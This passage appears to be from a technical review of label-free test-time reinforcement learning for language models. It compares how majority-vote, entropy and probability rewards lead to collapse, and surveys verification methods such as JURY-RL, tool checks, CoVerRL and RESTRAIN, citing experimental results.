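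For majority votes, He and colleagues start from a standard objective, the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. Maximizing this objective for a fixed reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% in one round, then to 92% and 97%, if each round uses the latest model as its reference. (If the reference is always the original model, the answer stays at 80%.) They prove that the probability tends to 100% as long as the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely. A fixed majority is a reasonable assumption when one answer has a clear lead and there are many samples, but not when two answers are close.

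To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics questions, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's top answer switched from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

### A rise, then a collapse

He et al. then trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on problems from American competitions (AIME and AMC). At first, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding true answers, and sometimes better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the penalty and the number of samples, but accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination,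 training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The five rewards they compared failed in different ways:

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Word probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short answers |
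| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each word | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen words | Repetitive text |

A model can easily raise the probability reward by giving short answers, because each extra word multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each word has a probability of 99%, a 100-word answer has a joint probability of 37% and a 200-word answer has 13%. The entropy rewards use averages instead, so a model can raise them by repeating a predictable phrase.

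In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, with 32 problems in each batch, training stayed stable when the problems came from a set of 32 or 128 and collapsed when the set had 512 or more. They got the same split when they repeated the runs with three random seeds. They suggest that on a small set the model learns individual answers without changing its general behaviour much, and it did stay closer to the original model. Training may also have had little left to learn from. With a set of 32 problems, the samples soon agreed on nearly every answer, and when the vote is unanimous every solution gets the same reward.

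The starting model also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200, while a version that had first learned from another model's worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. used this difference to measure starting models by their model collapse step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. In a fast version of the test, it ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from separate training with true answers.

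The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers. He et al. say the test needs no labels, but measuring the collapse step as they define it does require them, because counting correct rewards means knowing the true answers.

### A race between two close answers

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate what happens to the scores of two answers that start close together. In the simplest version, with step size η, a vote of 5 to 3 changes the gap between the scores by 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 × η, or 0.47η, in favour of the winner. A tie is broken by a coin flip and changes the gap by 0.5η in favour of the answer the flip selects.

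With a 60–40 start and eight samples, the average push towards the leading answer is 0.15η, but the standard deviation from one vote to the next is 0.40η, so any single step depends mostly on luck. As one answer pulls ahead, it wins more votes and its lead grows, so luck is likely to change the winner only in the early votes.

For small steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is

1 − Φ(g / (σ̄√η)),

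where g is the initial gap between the scores and σ̄ is a constant that adds up the noise of the votes, with later votes counting less. With two answers and eight samples, σ̄ comes to about 0.49, which gives these probabilities:

| Starting probabilities | Runner-up wins, η = 0.02 | Runner-up wins, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% and 48% | 12% | 30% |
| 55% and 45% | 0.2% | 10% |
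| 60% and 40% | below 0.1% | 0.5% |

In the first example, the right answer wins 29% of the individual votes, but with a step size of η = 0.1, training settles on it in only about one run in 200. Smaller steps make the leading answer even more likely to win because they average over more votes. As with self-training on two clusters, the result depends on which side of a boundary training starts, but here noise can push the model across it.

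Shared parameters move this boundary. On a question with ten options, training lowers the scores of the eight trailing options on average. If one of the two leading options shares more parameters with them than the other does, the same updates also lower that leader's score. The two leaders then no longer have equal chances when they start tied, and the model can be more likely to settle on the option that starts in second place.

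Hwang and colleagues measured this shift in units of the noise, σ̄√η. The median shift for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was 1.12. An answer that leads by half a unit loses 31% of the time without a shift, 73% with a shift of 1.12 against it, and 5% with the same shift in its favour.

They tested the theory on 500 questions per model from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options. Each run trained on a single question until one option reached 95% probability. Before training, they measured how strongly the options' scores depended on each other and simulated every race. They also tried a formula that includes the shift and one that ignores it. The table shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that the leader wins and the result (1 if it wins, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

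| Model | Simulation | Formula with the shift | Formula without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

For the two smaller models, the formula without the shift is about as good as a coin toss. The simulation also did better than a statistical model that Hwang and colleagues fitted to the actual results. The simulation's probabilities were less reliable as exact percentages, being too extreme for the smaller models and too cautious for the largest. A check before training flagged races in which a third option might catch up, and the table leaves these out. In the flagged races with three or more close options, a third option won 31% to 61% of the time.

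The training does not take into account which answer is right. In some runs, Hwang and colleagues kept training for 300 steps, and once an option had reached 95%, no other option overtook it on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

When the model trained on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when it trained on each question alone. Updates for one question can therefore determine which answer wins on another. The experiments cover only single-letter answers, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to long written reasoning.

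### Questions learned and questions spoiled

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through training with written solutions. They found that the right answer still wins some votes for a short period early in training, but rarely recovers after that. On the questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or doing much worse on, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and close to 0% by the last third of training.

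They count a question as learned if the share of correct samples rises from below 15% to at least 50%. It is degraded if the share starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 percentage points. Across three models and two benchmarks, 0.7% of the questions were learned and 21.6% degraded. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Model | Learned | Degraded |
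|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1 | 269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 4 |

The definitions exaggerate the imbalance. A question that falls from 75% to 50% counts as degraded, but one that rises from 30% to 90% doesn't count as learned.

The figures for the Llama model also don't fit its overall score. Accuracy on the degraded questions fell by 63 percentage points on average, so the model's final accuracy can't have been more than about 45%. Lin and colleagues report 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training. That score may come from an earlier point in the run. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report 61.6% for majority voting with the same model and benchmark. They trained for 10 passes through the questions, while Lin and colleagues trained for 30, so some of the damage may come from training too long.

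The problem seems worst when a question is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Qwen3-4B already solved most of the MATH-500 problems reliably, so votes mostly reinforced right answers. The Llama model got almost none of the hardest competition problems right to begin with, so its accuracy on them could not fall much.

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, which measures how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that needs no labels. It rises while answers compete and drops when one dominates. Their method, TTRL-Guard, gives smaller rewards while the flip rate is high and a small reward to common minority answers. It also skips many updates on questions where one answer dominates after competing with others. For the Llama model on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of questions with a marked drop from 60.2% to 28.0%.

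### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) defends majority voting by looking at whole batches instead of single questions. Training sums the gradients from many questions into one update of the shared parameters. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little influence on its own question, and the outcome depends on whether the errors from many questions add up.

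Errors in the gradient largely cancel unless they point in a common direction. A hundred vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions typically add up to a length of about 10, while a hundred in the same direction add up to 100. The useful part of the gradient has a common direction, so in a large batch it outgrows unrelated errors, however many there are.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the training direction from majority votes with the direction from true answers. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two directions were the same within the margin of error (a cosine of 1) on all five models. They also corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base by flipping them either at random or for the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the cosine between each corrupted direction and the uncorrupted one.

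| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Sampling error explains the values above 1.) Random flips shorten the step without changing its direction, but if the same number of flips all follow one rule, training can move away from the right answers.

Training with majority voting also corrected mistakes on questions outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. It became wrong on only 4.4% of the problems where it had been correct.

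He and colleagues report something similar for much smaller training sets. They chose 32 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base almost always had a wrong majority answer, then trained the model on them using majority votes as pseudo-labels. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC problems had improved. Some of the gain may not come from the votes, since Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

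In this experiment, the wrong answers on the 32 training problems became fixed, as Hwang and Lin and their colleagues would expect, while the model improved on other problems. Both sides can be right because Lin and colleagues counted damage on the training questions, whereas Wilson and colleagues mostly measured the effect on the whole batch and on new questions.

The length of training matters too. Wilson and colleagues trained for about 20 steps, within the early phase when He and colleagues also saw gains. Even in these short runs, errors from different steps pointed slightly in the same direction, so they built up somewhat faster than unrelated errors would. Training on true answers also gave a better final model than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after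 training on true answers.

Cancellation also requires many questions with unrelated mistakes. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction starts to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions per batch. They used batches of 256. They expect majority voting to fail if a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, for example because of a widespread misconception.

They also expect trouble when the same questions come up repeatedly, but He and colleagues' 32-problem runs used every problem 600 times and didn't collapse. If unanimous votes had already stopped most of the training, as suggested above, further repetition would have done little harm.

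### Checking the vote

A method needs evidence besides the vote to tell a right answer from a popular one. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proof. A program tries to translate the problem and the most popular answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and to prove the answer correct. If this succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1.

If it fails, the method penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the others. Suppose five of eight samples give one answer, two give a second and one gives a third. With a penalty setting of 1, the rewards are −0.23 for each of the five, 0.49 for each of the two and 0.18 for the last.

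A right answer can go unproved because the translation or the search for a proof fails. The method can then penalise that answer and reward a wrong one that came second. On three models, *JURY-RL* still did better than other label-free methods on mathematics problems. It matched training on true answers when the model had one attempt at each problem, and did better when the model had several attempts and only one had to be right.

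Liao and colleagues use a weaker check that is easier to run. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's answer. If the two match, the solution gets five votes instead of one. A right answer reached by three solutions, one of them confirmed, would then beat a wrong answer reached by five unconfirmed solutions, by 7 votes to 5. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training with majority votes and 20.8% after training with the check.

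The checker was right about a solution only 73% of the time, which may be why giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed one. With a very weak checker, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting. A more reliable check can make a much larger difference. On logic puzzles where a solver could test each answer, majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the check raised it to 78.5%.

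CoVerRL has the model check its own answers without outside evidence. The model checks a sample of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and training skips the question unless more than half pass. The model learns to check by treating the majority answer as correct and the least common answer as incorrect, so the checker is also trained on pseudo-labels. Even so, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

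Pan and colleagues report average gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points over majority voting, but these include a second attempt after the model has checked its own work. On the first attempt the gains are 2.7 to 3.8 points. When Lin and colleagues ran CoVerRL on three models, it beat majority voting by 3.5, 1.0 and 0.4 points.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) relies less on weak votes, but doesn't check answers. It spreads the reward over several answers according to their share of the votes. When even the most popular answer has few votes, it penalises all the samples. It also gives less weight to questions on which the original model's answers varied widely, and keeps these weights fixed so that growing confidence during training can't raise them.

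The table compares average accuracy after training. The benchmarks and starting models differ between methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Starting model | Majority vote | With the method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool verification | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9% | 48.8% | – |
| CoVerRL, first attempt | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | – |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 45.5% | – |
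| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| RESTRAIN | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base | 30.6% | 35.8% | 39.6% |

With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN's average across four mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks is within half a point of training on true answers. The training problems were all mathematics. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, majority voting averages 40.0%, RESTRAIN 46.1% and training on true answers 49.0%. The gap is smaller in the overall average because RESTRAIN scores higher on the science questions than the model trained on true answers.
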